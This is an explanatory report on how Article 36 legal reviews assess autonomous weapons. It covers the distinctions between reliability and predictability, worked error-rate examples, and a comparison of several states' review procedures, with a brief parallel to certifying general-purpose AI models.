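# How weapons review law defines, tests and certifies predictability, and what general-purpose AI can take from it

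## What a weapons review is and which legal rules it applies

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of whether using a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States carry it out, often in secret, before they field the weapon. The main legal basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Protocol is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, traces the idea of review back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small exploding projectiles.

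Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This makes legal review difficult, because the lawyer who tells a defence ministry whether it may field the weapon has to assess what the weapon will attack in places where nobody has yet sent it. Some autonomous weapons are already in service. Buchan's example is Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, which detects incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit a populated area and decides whether to fire. Rockets in flight are fairly easy to recognise, unlike fighters in a crowded street.

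States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report on them in September 2026. Outside the armed forces, a related question arises with general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and have no single declared use. Anyone who wants to certify one also has to judge in advance how it will behave in situations that no tester has tried.

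### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 applies to the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. At each of these stages, a party to the Protocol must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. A weapon may be lawful in open desert but unlawful in a town, in which case the reviewer has to find out which circumstances make its use unlawful.

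The drafters did not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare", so reviewers have had to decide what each term covers. Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument for conducting attacks, together with its integral components. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method is the general way in which a force uses either, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms. These definitions cover much more than explosives. Buchan argues that the duty to review extends to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that sift data to propose people and buildings as targets, even though human officers make the final decision.

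The duty to review a weapon begins at the study stage, which includes research that a state pays companies or universities to do. Surveillance software written for the police is also covered once the state sees a military use for it. The review can be light at this stage and becomes more thorough during development, when there are prototypes and test results to examine. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends that states review the weapons they produce themselves at the design stage, again during prototype testing, and in any case before signing a production contract.

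The acquisition stage covers states that buy their weapons. A buyer must do its own review and may not rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, warned that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about accuracy, effects and even legality, and Buchan repeats the warning. The buyer may also plan to use the weapon in a way its maker never considered. Adoption, when the weapon enters service, is the last stage, and the review here can be short if the state has already reviewed the weapon properly.

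One reason to start a review early is to avoid paying for a weapon the state cannot lawfully use. A weapon's characteristics and expected role also change during development, so the ICRC recommends a new review whenever there is new evidence about how the weapon performs, including after purchase.

### Which states it binds

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out weapons reviews, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. Some of the others may carry out reviews without disclosing them, but Buchan concludes that many probably do not meet the obligation at all.

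The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, and they are the only non-parties known to review weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense describes its reviews as a matter of policy, under which an authorised attorney checks an intended purchase against domestic law and the country's international obligations. The United States has told the GGE that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a duty. Turkey, another non-party, was also careful about whether reviews are a duty. Its delegate told the GGE's closing session in September 2026 that each state would conduct the legal reviews mentioned in the report "in accordance with its own obligations", according to the United Nations transcript.

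Whether non-parties have a duty to review is still in dispute. One view, in *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017), is that Article 36 only wrote down the existing customary duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith. The ICRC's guide argues similarly that because a state may not use illegal weapons, it has to find out which of its weapons are illegal. Buchan accepts a narrower duty. All states must "respect and ensure respect" for IHL, and in Buchan's view they cannot do so without reviewing a weapon before fielding it. That duty would not extend back to the study stage, and the review would test the weapon against IHL alone. Buchan's position seems the most defensible, given how little practice there is among states outside the treaty.

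The dispute matters less to the reviewing lawyer than one might expect. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* lists three questions American reviewers ask: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. A reviewer in a state party asks the same three. What gets reviewed differs more. Buchan notes that the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means or methods of warfare more generally, so a tool that only recommends targets could require a review elsewhere but not in the United States.

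### The rules a reviewer applies

The ICRC recommends that a review start with specific bans. Treaties and customary law prohibit poison, biological and chemical weapons, bullets that expand in the body, and lasers designed to blind. Some bans, such as the one on anti-personnel mines, bind only the states that have joined the treaty. The CCW's protocols also restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons. No treaty yet bans or restricts autonomous weapons as a class. The ICRC (2026) has urged states to negotiate one in 2027 that would ban systems designed or used to target people directly and limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

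If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to general rules that cover every weapon. Article 35(2) of the Protocol bans weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. To apply it, a reviewer weighs medical evidence, such as the size of the wound and the likely death rate, against the weapon's military purpose. This rule mostly concerns the munition, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a machine aimed the gun. But how a weapon selects its targets can also matter. Buchan suggests that a reviewer should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures and vehicles with nobody present, which would require a person or the system itself to establish that nobody is there. Article 35(3) adds a ban on methods or means that "may be expected" to cause environmental harm that is at once severe, lasting and widespread.

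Article 51(4) bears most directly on autonomy. It prohibits two kinds of indiscriminate weapon:

- one that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective";
- one whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires.

The Protocol prohibits either kind, whatever the user's intentions, because it is of a nature to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction.

Other rules govern each attack, and the commander normally applies them at the time. Distinction requires that attacks be directed only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require a commander to do everything feasible to reduce that harm, even where it would not be excessive. Buchan shows how much these rules depend on context with the example of a soldier who fires into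 dense woodland after hearing a rustle. If the soldier knows nothing else, the attack is probably indiscriminate. If the soldier has intelligence that the enemy is preparing an attack from those trees, it probably is not. The rifle would pass review in both cases, and the reviewer can leave the decision to fire to the soldier. An autonomous weapon makes this division much harder to keep, because no person is there to judge the context after activation.

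Views differ on how much further a review must go. Article 36 refers to any rule of international law that binds the state, and Buchan reads this as including human rights and environmental law. The ICRC also wants reviewers to consider the Martens clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. If the clause is a rule in its own right, it could count heavily against machines that select people as targets. Buchan finds that state practice does not support reading it as a separate rule, and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules.

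### Where prediction enters

Neither Article 36 nor any of these general rules contains the word "predictability", but the general rules use phrases such as "cannot be directed", "cannot be limited" and "may be expected", which concern what a weapon will do after launch. To apply them, a lawyer needs evidence about the weapon as well as the treaty text.

The ICRC's guide lists the evidence a reviewer should consider, including the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism (with failure rates), the area the weapon covers, and whether its foreseeable effects can be confined to the target or controlled in time and space. The ICRC also recommends that the reviewing authority have the power to order tests. Reviewers therefore need test data to judge whether a weapon is lawful, not because a treaty clause requires testing.

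The law gives much less guidance on how good the data must be. A weapon that hits the wrong object once in a thousand engagements can be directed, in any ordinary sense of the words, and one that does so every other time arguably cannot, but the treaty sets no threshold between them. The ICRC attaches no figures to its list either. The wording "cannot be directed" also sets a high bar for banning a weapon outright, because it is hard to say that a weapon cannot be directed if forces can aim it properly in some realistic setting.

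Reviews therefore have most of their practical effect through the conditions placed on approval. A reviewer may approve a weapon with limits on its use, which then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, or may require design changes first. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show that it tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders these findings as a checklist. This only works if the tests have found the conditions in which performance drops, because otherwise the reviewer has no reason to restrict the vehicle's use in them.

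### Normal or expected use

The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits a weapons review to the weapon's "normal or expected use", and a state need not "foresee or analyse all possible misuses", since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. States have adopted this limit in their own procedures. Belgium's review commission, for instance, considers only normal and foreseen use (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017, *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*).

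The standard is workable for an artillery shell. The crew chooses the coordinates, the shell follows a ballistic path, and engineers can measure on a firing range how widely the shells scatter and how many fail to explode. A school next to the target may well make the attack unlawful, but it does not change where the shell goes. The reviewer can therefore describe the weapon's behaviour once and leave the choice of target to the commander.

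An autonomous weapon selects targets based on what its sensors pick up, so the light, the terrain and the other objects in view affect what it aims at. "Expected use" therefore has to include the range of scenes the system may meet as well as the orders its operators may give. A unit could follow the manual exactly and the weapon could still attack the wrong thing. That would not be misuse, so the reviewer still has to consider it under the standard.

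It is less clear whether a review must cover enemy action. Buchan describes an adversary who alters a school bus's appearance so that a system misidentifies it as a military transport. A careful reviewer should probably consider this case, even though one could call it abnormal, because deception is ordinary in war and the ICRC's exclusion concerns misuse of the weapon, not deception by an enemy.

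Buchan concludes that technical experts must satisfy reviewers that an AI-enabled system is "explainable, predictable, and secure". If they fail, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive tasks or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If such limits would not be enough, the state must not deploy it. The Protocol does not use the word "predictable", but it fairly describes what reviewers need to know before answering the questions the Protocol requires them to answer.

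The weapon under review is also becoming harder to identify. The GGE's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weaponry and other technology, "operating together", that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator's intervention. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that in a network of sensors and launchers, this combination may change from one engagement to the next. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might need an Article 36 review because it could feed data into an attack. The GGE's Chair also put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A reviewer who judges a system by its normal or expected use applies a narrower test, because a system could fit the GGE's description through a capability that its owner never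 plans to use.

Under Buchan's reading of "study" and "means of warfare", a state that examines a general-purpose AI model for use in targeting should already be reviewing it. But such a model has no normal use to review, so the state has to define one by specifying the task, the setting and the limits. The review's findings will hold only while the state's forces keep to those terms.

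## What predictability means and how it differs from reliability

Before a state sets the terms on which its forces may use an autonomous weapon, it has to know what the weapon will do under those terms. People who debate these weapons often use several terms for that knowledge interchangeably. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a policy paper on military AI, groups explainability, understandability, predictability, reliability and other properties under transparency. A weapon can have one of these properties and lack another, so a reviewer who asks for evidence that a weapon is predictable may receive evidence of a different property.

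| Property | What someone wants to know |
|---|---|
| Reliability | How often does the system do its job without failing, in stated conditions? |
| Technical predictability | Does it give consistent outputs for the same inputs? |
| Operational predictability | Can its users foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in a real setting? |
| Understandability | Can the people responsible for it grasp how it works? |
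| Explainability | Can anyone give the reasons for a particular output? |
| Traceability | Do the records let an investigator reconstruct what happened? |

### Reliability and the kinds of predictability

Reliability is the easiest of these to express as a number. The US Department of Defense defines it as the probability that a system will perform without failure over a set interval and under specified conditions, according to Mesmer's (2025) survey of 197 articles that define the word. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines it similarly, as "a measure of how often a system fails". *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, because a general judgment about the weapon will seldom be accurate.

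The ICRC defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the effects. In the broad sense, this means knowing the outcome of activating the weapon. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which the weapon carries out its task. An anti-personnel mine may detonate every time something heavy enough presses on it, which makes it highly reliable and, in the narrow sense, highly predictable. It is unpredictable in the broad sense because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The ICRC also gives the example of a loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, that attacks radars. It may detect the right kind of signal and dive on it every time, but its user does not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians are nearby. A weapon can also fail often even though its general behaviour and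 likely effects are predictable.

Engineers may instead call a system predictable when its outputs are consistent. A neural network with fixed settings can return the same answer for the same image every time, even though nobody can say which features of the image produced it. That network has technical predictability but fails the ICRC's narrow test, which requires knowledge of the process. This consistency is also less useful in the field than in the laboratory, because a weapon never meets exactly the same scene twice and a slightly different image may produce a different answer.

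Reviewers and commanders most need operational predictability, which nobody can judge from the weapon alone. According to the ICRC, it depends on the system's technical design, the environment, how the system interacts with that environment, and how complex the task is. A system that behaves predictably over open sea may stop doing so in a harbour. Adding sensors or more complex software can also make a system harder to predict. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), argues that machine learning can make a system more accurate at a task while making the way it performs the task less predictable.

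Definitions from outside the legal debate put more weight on results. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable indicators such as performance and safety, whether for a single query or for the whole field. Neither definition makes predictability good in itself. A weapon that always mistook ambulances for troop carriers would be predictable, but it would be unlawful to use near ambulances.

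### Understanding, explaining and tracing

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that an AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can make sense of. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise the study's findings and add that predictability and understandability are "not static or universally measurable qualities". How well operators can anticipate a system depends partly on the setting and partly on their own capacity to understand it. This goes further than the ICRC's 2019 account, in which predictability depends on the system, the task and the environment. If UNIDIR is right, the same weapon in the same desert could be predictable to an experienced crew and unpredictable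 to a new one, and a reviewer would have to assess the crew's training as well as the weapon.

Users need an understanding of how a system works in general before they activate it, whereas people usually ask for an explanation of a particular output afterwards. The distinction is not firm, since Wood (2024) describes research on explainable AI as work on explaining systems and making them understandable to stakeholders. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision, proposes making "explicability" a legal requirement, which would prohibit some kinds of system and give national reviewers a basis for scrutiny.

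Traceability mainly requires records of training data, software versions, the orders a unit gave and what the sensors registered. A log might record that a weapon classed a bus as a troop carrier with 94% confidence, then fired, but not why. Spazian and colleagues note that investigators must establish why the system behaved as it did and whether those responsible could reasonably have anticipated the effects, so they need an explanation as well as the log.

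The ICRC (2021) combines several of these properties when it describes an unpredictable autonomous weapon. It recommends a treaty ban on weapons designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ICRC calls this whole category "unpredictable", although prediction is only one of the three requirements. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether a weapon must fail all three to be banned. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) mostly resolves this, because its summary replaces "and" with "or". The summary also covers the weapon's functioning as well as its effects. An opaque weapon with an excellent test record would therefore fail the ICRC's test, but it could pass one based on the definition Taddeo and colleagues use.

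Authors disagree about whether good statistics are enough. The ICRC objects to opaque weapons for two reasons. First, people who cannot tell what would trigger a strike cannot limit its effects. Second, they cannot explain afterwards why the weapon struck a particular person or object, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. The second objection holds even if the statistics are very good. The first is weaker if testers have measured the weapon thoroughly in the conditions where it will be used, and how much weaker depends on the kind of errors it makes.

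### Two seekers with the same error rate

Suppose a military force can choose between two seekers (the parts of guided weapons that find and recognise targets). Seeker A misidentifies 5% of targets, at random. Seeker B misidentifies 50% of targets in fog and none otherwise, and fog occurs 10% of the time. B's overall error rate is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, the same as A's, so a single reliability score would be identical for both.

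A reviewer can eliminate B's errors by forbidding its use in fog, though this makes the weapon unavailable a tenth of the time. No such restriction helps with A, because nothing observable beforehand distinguishes its correct identifications from its wrong ones. For A, the reviewer can accept the 5% error rate, send the weapon back for redesign or have a person confirm each target.

B's errors are also more clustered than A's. If a unit makes ten attacks in the same weather, A has a 40% chance of at least one misidentification (1 − 0.95¹⁰). B has a 10% chance, but when it errs, it does so in about five of the ten attacks. A commander who knows nothing about the weather might reasonably prefer either system, but one who has a forecast should prefer B.

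The difference between the two seekers depends partly on what the testers recorded. If they had not recorded visibility during the trials, B's errors would have looked as random as A's. A's errors may also have a cause that nobody has found yet. This is the best practical argument for understandability. An engineer who knows that B relies on the contrast between a vehicle and its background can expect trouble in smoke and dust as well. A team that has only test scores would have to test in those conditions to find out.

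The order about fog also has a weakness, because the weather can change after launch. The ICRC expects users to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, and it lists weather and time of day among the things that can affect a sensor. If the weapon loiters for six hours, the order would have to take into account the forecast for the whole area and period, or the weapon would need a way to detect fog and hold fire.

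A's total number of errors is still predictable. Over 1,000 identifications it will make about 50, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. A defence ministry can plan around that figure, but a commander about to launch a single weapon knows only that the attack has a one-in-twenty chance of going wrong, and has no way of telling whether it will.

### The rate or the single attack

Whether the rate or the single attack matters legally depends on who is making the assessment. A weapons review concerns the weapon in its normal or expected use, so a rate is relevant evidence. According to the ICRC's 2026 paper, an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in *all* of its normal or expected circumstances, which is stricter than the words "cannot be directed" alone. On the ICRC's reading, B fails wherever fog is normal, until the reviewer excludes fog from its permitted use.

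The rules on attacks apply to each attack in its particular circumstances. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as one attack when a weapon can strike several times. It considers every selection and engagement of a specific target to be an attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must ensure at activation that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the rules, whoever or whatever triggers them. Each strike must be lawful regardless of the others, and if A makes twenty strikes in one operation, the chance of at least one misidentification is 64%.

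Taken literally, the ICRC's phrase would rule out A, and probably any weapon whose sensor sometimes errs. The rest of the paper is less strict. It refers to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable", and its proposed ban on uses that nobody can predict would apply where a user cannot be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will be lawful. It also says commanders are expected to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who hits a bus because of an honest and reasonable mistake has not necessarily broken the law. This defence does not clearly cover A's errors, because the commander knew about the one-in-twenty risk before launch and accepted it.

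Both the rate and the single attack therefore matter. A rate from trials helps a commander judge an attack only if it holds in the conditions of that attack, including the place and weather. B's overall rate of 5% is useless for this because its actual rate isn't 5% in any weather.

### From a legal rule to a measurable claim

A reviewer who wants test evidence has to turn a legal rule into something that a trial could show to be false. This takes four steps, here for a weapon that hunts armoured vehicles:

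1. **The rule.** Forces may direct attacks only at military objectives.
2. **The behaviour that would break it.** The weapon selects a civilian vehicle as an armoured one and fires.
3. **The conditions of use.** Daylight, visibility over two kilometres, rural roads, no more than two hours of operation, and no known decoys.
4. **The error rate allowed.** The weapon selects no more than one in every *N* civilian vehicles that it examines.

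The law supplies the first step, and engineers can supply most of the second and third. The ICRC describes where failures can arise: the target profile may not match what the law counts as a military objective, the sensor may miss what it needs to detect, the software may trigger the strike wrongly, or the munition may land in the wrong place. If each of these four parts works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 96% of the time. Spazian and colleagues add that a review should identify the factors that cause failures, model their effects, and determine whether the training and test environments closely match where the force will use the weapon.

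The second step is difficult for some rules. The law protects a soldier who is surrendering, but the ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if the motive is to supply the enemy, because that counts as taking part in the fighting, but not if the motive is personal gain. The ICRC says such judgements "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". If no one can specify the behaviour in terms a sensor can measure, there is no error rate to test. The method therefore suits weapons aimed at tanks, radars and warships much better than weapons aimed at people.

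The third step affects what the fourth one means. Suppose a seeker wrongly selects 1% of the civilian vehicles it examines. It will select none on a desert road with no civilian traffic, but in a town where it examines 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will select about ten, perhaps more than the number of tanks there. An allowance per vehicle examined is therefore a poor guide to harm without an estimate of the traffic.

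Neither law nor engineering sets a value for *N*. In 2019 the ICRC discussed a self-driving car that labels an object "89% stop sign" or "94% pedestrian". It asked whether such figures must reach 99.9%, and how anyone could be certain of having reached that level when every figure is an estimate. It did not propose 99.9% or any other number as a standard, and its 2021 and 2026 papers use "sufficiently" without giving a figure. The example also mixes confidence with accuracy. "94% pedestrian" expresses the software's confidence in one identification, which equals its accuracy only if tests show that it is right 94% of the time when it gives that score.

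In its 2020 study, UNIDIR asked what level of predictability would be appropriate in a given use and how to assure it. In *Mystery Machines*, which announced the study, UNIDIR said it was not clear how to measure or enforce such thresholds. The study's recommendations include standard metrics for grading both predictability and understandability, according to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. A year later Spazian and colleagues still called such metrics an open technical challenge.

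A treaty can set a maximum failure rate if states choose to negotiate one, and they have done so for simpler weapons. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines covers anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from aircraft or artillery. Makers must design them so that no more than 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. These figures limit how long a mine stays dangerous, but not whom it kills.

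No treaty sets a figure for the allowance, so it needs another basis. One possible basis is human performance, since proponents of autonomous weapons often argue that machines will comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC rejects that comparison because people use both autonomous weapons and other weapons. It would instead compare the consequences when people use weapons against targets they choose with the consequences when they do not specifically choose the targets. The rule on precautions also requires comparing the consequences of different weapons. If a remotely controlled drone is available and would cause less civilian harm, the commander may have to use it, however well the autonomous weapon scores. The limit is therefore relative and depends on which other weapons are available.

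The acceptable error rate also depends on the consequences of an error. IEET cites the usual formula for risk, probability multiplied by consequence, and contrasts an autonomous machine gun with an autonomous system that can launch a ballistic missile. A 1% error rate would not carry the same risk for both, so one figure seems unlikely to work for all autonomous weapons. A reviewer could still state a figure for one weapon, one type of target and one set of conditions, and record who chose it and why.

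### How much foresight is enough

All autonomous weapons are inherently somewhat unpredictable, because the user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The ICRC accepted this in the same 2021 paper in which it asked for a ban on unpredictable weapons. Testing reduces the unpredictability but cannot remove it, because no test programme covers every situation. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, describes failures that are certain to happen but impossible to anticipate. When UNIDIR released that study, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

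The law does not require perfection either, since its rules concern expected harm and feasible precautions. Armies lawfully use artillery shells, for example, even though they scatter. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a talk, questions both what predictability requires of a weapon and whether it is the right aim, arguing that focusing on it is "unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". This is partly right, because a weapon can cause terrible harm even when its effects are predictable. But it is a less convincing argument against asking for predictability, since a commander who cannot foresee the outcome cannot avoid an awful one.

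The ICRC replies that commanders must still foresee effects well enough to judge each attack, and that using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate is "tantamount to blind firing". It proposes strict limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the presence of civilians, so that the commander has less to foresee. Like barring Seeker B from fog, these limits remove the situations in which nobody can say what the weapon will do, without improving the weapon itself.

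The ICRC is less persuasive on complex swarms. It says their performance can be known only as "probability distributions", and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects from these. It concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But the scatter of artillery shells is also a probability distribution, so the use of probabilities is not enough to support the objection. It holds only if nobody can tie a swarm's distribution to conditions that a commander can check before launch. That may well be true of many swarms today, but it has to be settled by tests.

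Making responsibility depend on foresight also creates a problem. Spazian and colleagues point out that if a review gives a force no specific reason to expect a certain failure, it may not be possible to hold anyone responsible when that failure kills civilians. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail in some way, and this general knowledge might itself be a reason to anticipate harm. If only specific warnings counted, a state could reduce its responsibility by testing less. The duty to review partly guards against this, since a state that has not looked for failures has no basis for calling the weapon lawful.

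## How states carry out weapons reviews

Article 36 does not specify how a state should look for a weapon's failures, or who should do it. According to the ICRC's commentary, the article implies a duty to set up internal procedures, and other parties to the Protocol may ask about them. Buchan notes that the law does not require a standing committee. A single defence official could carry out a review, or a field commander could do so with a legal adviser, although a commander would often lack the technical knowledge to assess a weapon that uses AI.

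Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled descriptions of nine states' procedures from answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The descriptions date from December 2017, so some of the rules may have changed. They are the states' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what the rules provide for than of what reviewers do.

### One review from request to decision

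The Netherlands is a useful example because it set up its review commission in 1978 and has described the procedure in detail. If the Dutch army wanted to buy a loitering munition that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds, it would start the review by sending a request by email or memo to the secretary of the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use. There is a faster route for urgent operational needs.

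This kind of trigger depends on someone in the armed forces recognising that the purchase needs a review. Sweden relies less on the buyer's judgment, because an ordinance obliges its armed forces and defence agencies to report all weapon projects. In Belgium, whoever runs a programme must notify the head of the defence ministry's legal department, who can stop the process by finding that the item is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. This step would not exclude a loitering munition, but it might keep software that only recommends targets from reaching the Belgian commission.

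States also start reviews at different points. Switzerland starts when officials draft the specifications, may review again once they have chosen a model, and needs confirmation that the weapon complies with international law before making the final decision to buy. Norway prefers to start in the concept or study phase. A reviewer who starts that early can still influence the design but has no test results, which is a good reason to review in stages, as Germany may do for complex weapons.

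In the Netherlands, a working group investigates the weapon. A senior ministry lawyer chairs it, and its members come from the policy, planning, equipment and medical branches, the three services and the military police. The group can invite outside experts. It sends a draft opinion to the commission, which the Chief of Defence chairs. Both bodies decide by consensus, so the lawyers can block an approval. The army, which wants the weapon, also has a seat in the working group and can block a refusal.

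British reviews are more clearly the work of lawyers. A team of lawyers from the army, navy and air force writes the advice. The experts they consulted confirm the facts, and another lawyer checks the advice before it goes to the ministry.

The working group's file starts with the manufacturer's technical specifications. How far the group trusts them depends on the weapon and on past experience with the company, but it at least checks them against public sources. If the data are insufficient, the commission can ask the army to test the weapon, have the manufacturer run tests the commission specifies, or send the weapon to a scientific institute. It never relies on a manufacturer's claim that a weapon is lawful. It may accept a foreign government's assessment if that government explains its reasoning or the Dutch have had good experience with its reviews. This is more lenient than Buchan's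 position that a buyer may not rely on another state's opinion.

The German rules are more specific about the file, which must include a full technical description covering the weapon's intended use, actual effects and reliability, and any risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. Where relevant, medical experts describe the weapon's effects on the human body. Dutch reviewers, by contrast, do not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, because the procurement process already examines it to protect Dutch soldiers and to avoid wasting a tight budget.

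That division of labour makes sense for a rifle but not for the loitering munition. A buyer cares most about how many tanks the munition finds. If it misses 30% of them, it is a poor purchase, but the misses themselves do not endanger civilians. If it finds nearly every tank but also attacks 3% of the tractors it sees, the lawyer should not be satisfied, even if the buyer is. Procurement officials may record both error rates as reliability data, but the lawyer needs to see the rate of attacks on tractors separately.

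The reviewers then apply the specific bans and the general rules. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) puts the Martens clause last, for cases that neither the bans nor the rules settle. States add their own questions. Norway considers treaties it expects to join soon and whether allies fighting alongside its forces have different legal obligations. New Zealand may consider whether a weapon that is harmless to adults could injure a foetus.

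No specific ban covers the loitering munition, so the review will mostly depend on whether forces can direct it at military objectives in the places where they expect to use it. Germany will introduce a weapon only if there is "a sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which its use would be lawful. A munition that is safe only in empty desert might therefore fail a German review, even though it would satisfy a narrow reading of the treaty, which requires only that forces can direct the weapon in some realistic setting.

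### Approval, conditions and refusal

The Dutch commission can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions, or reject it. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence and bind the entire armed forces. For the loitering munition, they might limit flights to daylight and to areas without civilian traffic. The commission can also require a new review after a set period.

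Belgium's military academy studied non-lethal projectiles by firing them at stand-ins for the human body and modelling the impact numerically. The country's review commission used these studies to recommend guidelines for users, including safe firing distances. A soldier can follow a rule about distance fairly easily, but a rule barring the loitering munition from areas with tractors would be harder to follow because someone would first have to find out where the tractors are.

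American reviewers have less control over conditions. The attorney who reviews a weapon can advise on training or rules of engagement but generally cannot impose limits alone, because other offices write those rules through separate procedures. A limit the attorney considers essential could therefore never reach the unit unless someone is responsible for following it up.

In the Netherlands the Minister of Defence makes the final decision, and there is no formal appeal. In practice the reviewers warn the army early if the answer is likely to be no, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. Other states give the reviewer more or less power:

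- **New Zealand:** the armed forces may not bring a weapon into service unless it passes review by the Director of Defence Legal Services, and there is no appeal.
- **Germany:** the legal assessment is binding unless someone with authority overrules it, but it is not itself a decision to buy.
- **Belgium:** the commission advises the Chief of Defence, who usually follows the advice. If the members disagree, the advice sets out their different opinions.
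- **Norway:** the Chief of Defence, the minister or the government may set the committee's findings aside, although these carry great weight.
- **Sweden:** the reviewing delegation approves or does not approve a project, but its decisions are not legally binding, and the authority that asked for the review can appeal to the government.

If a minister overrules a reviewer who correctly found a weapon unlawful, the state still breaks its legal obligations by using it.

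### Six procedures compared

The table summarises six of the procedures that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, as they stood in 2017.

| State | Legal basis | Who reviews | When | Test data | Reliability, predictability or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ministry regulation, 2016 | Steering group of ministry departments, led by lawyers | As early as possible, in phases if complex | Group can request more; project team tests throughout procurement | File must cover reliability and remaining risks |
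| Netherlands | Ministerial decisions, 2007 and 2014 | Working group and commission; minister decides | When a service asks | Commission can ask the service, the maker or an institute to test | Reliability usually left to procurement |
| Norway | Ministry directive, 2003 | Chief of Defence, with an advisory committee | Concept or study phase | No testing procedure described | Not mentioned |
| Sweden | Government ordinance, 2007 | Independent delegation chosen by the government | On request, preferably early | Requesting authority must ensure testing; delegation can ask for more | Not mentioned |
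| Switzerland | Ministry ordinance and military directive | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the ministry | From specifications to final purchase | Maker supplies documents; state tests if necessary | Not mentioned |
| United Kingdom | Formal system since joining the Protocol in 1998 | Military lawyers | Varies; may last as long as development | Maker and forces supply documents; ministry may test independently | Not mentioned |

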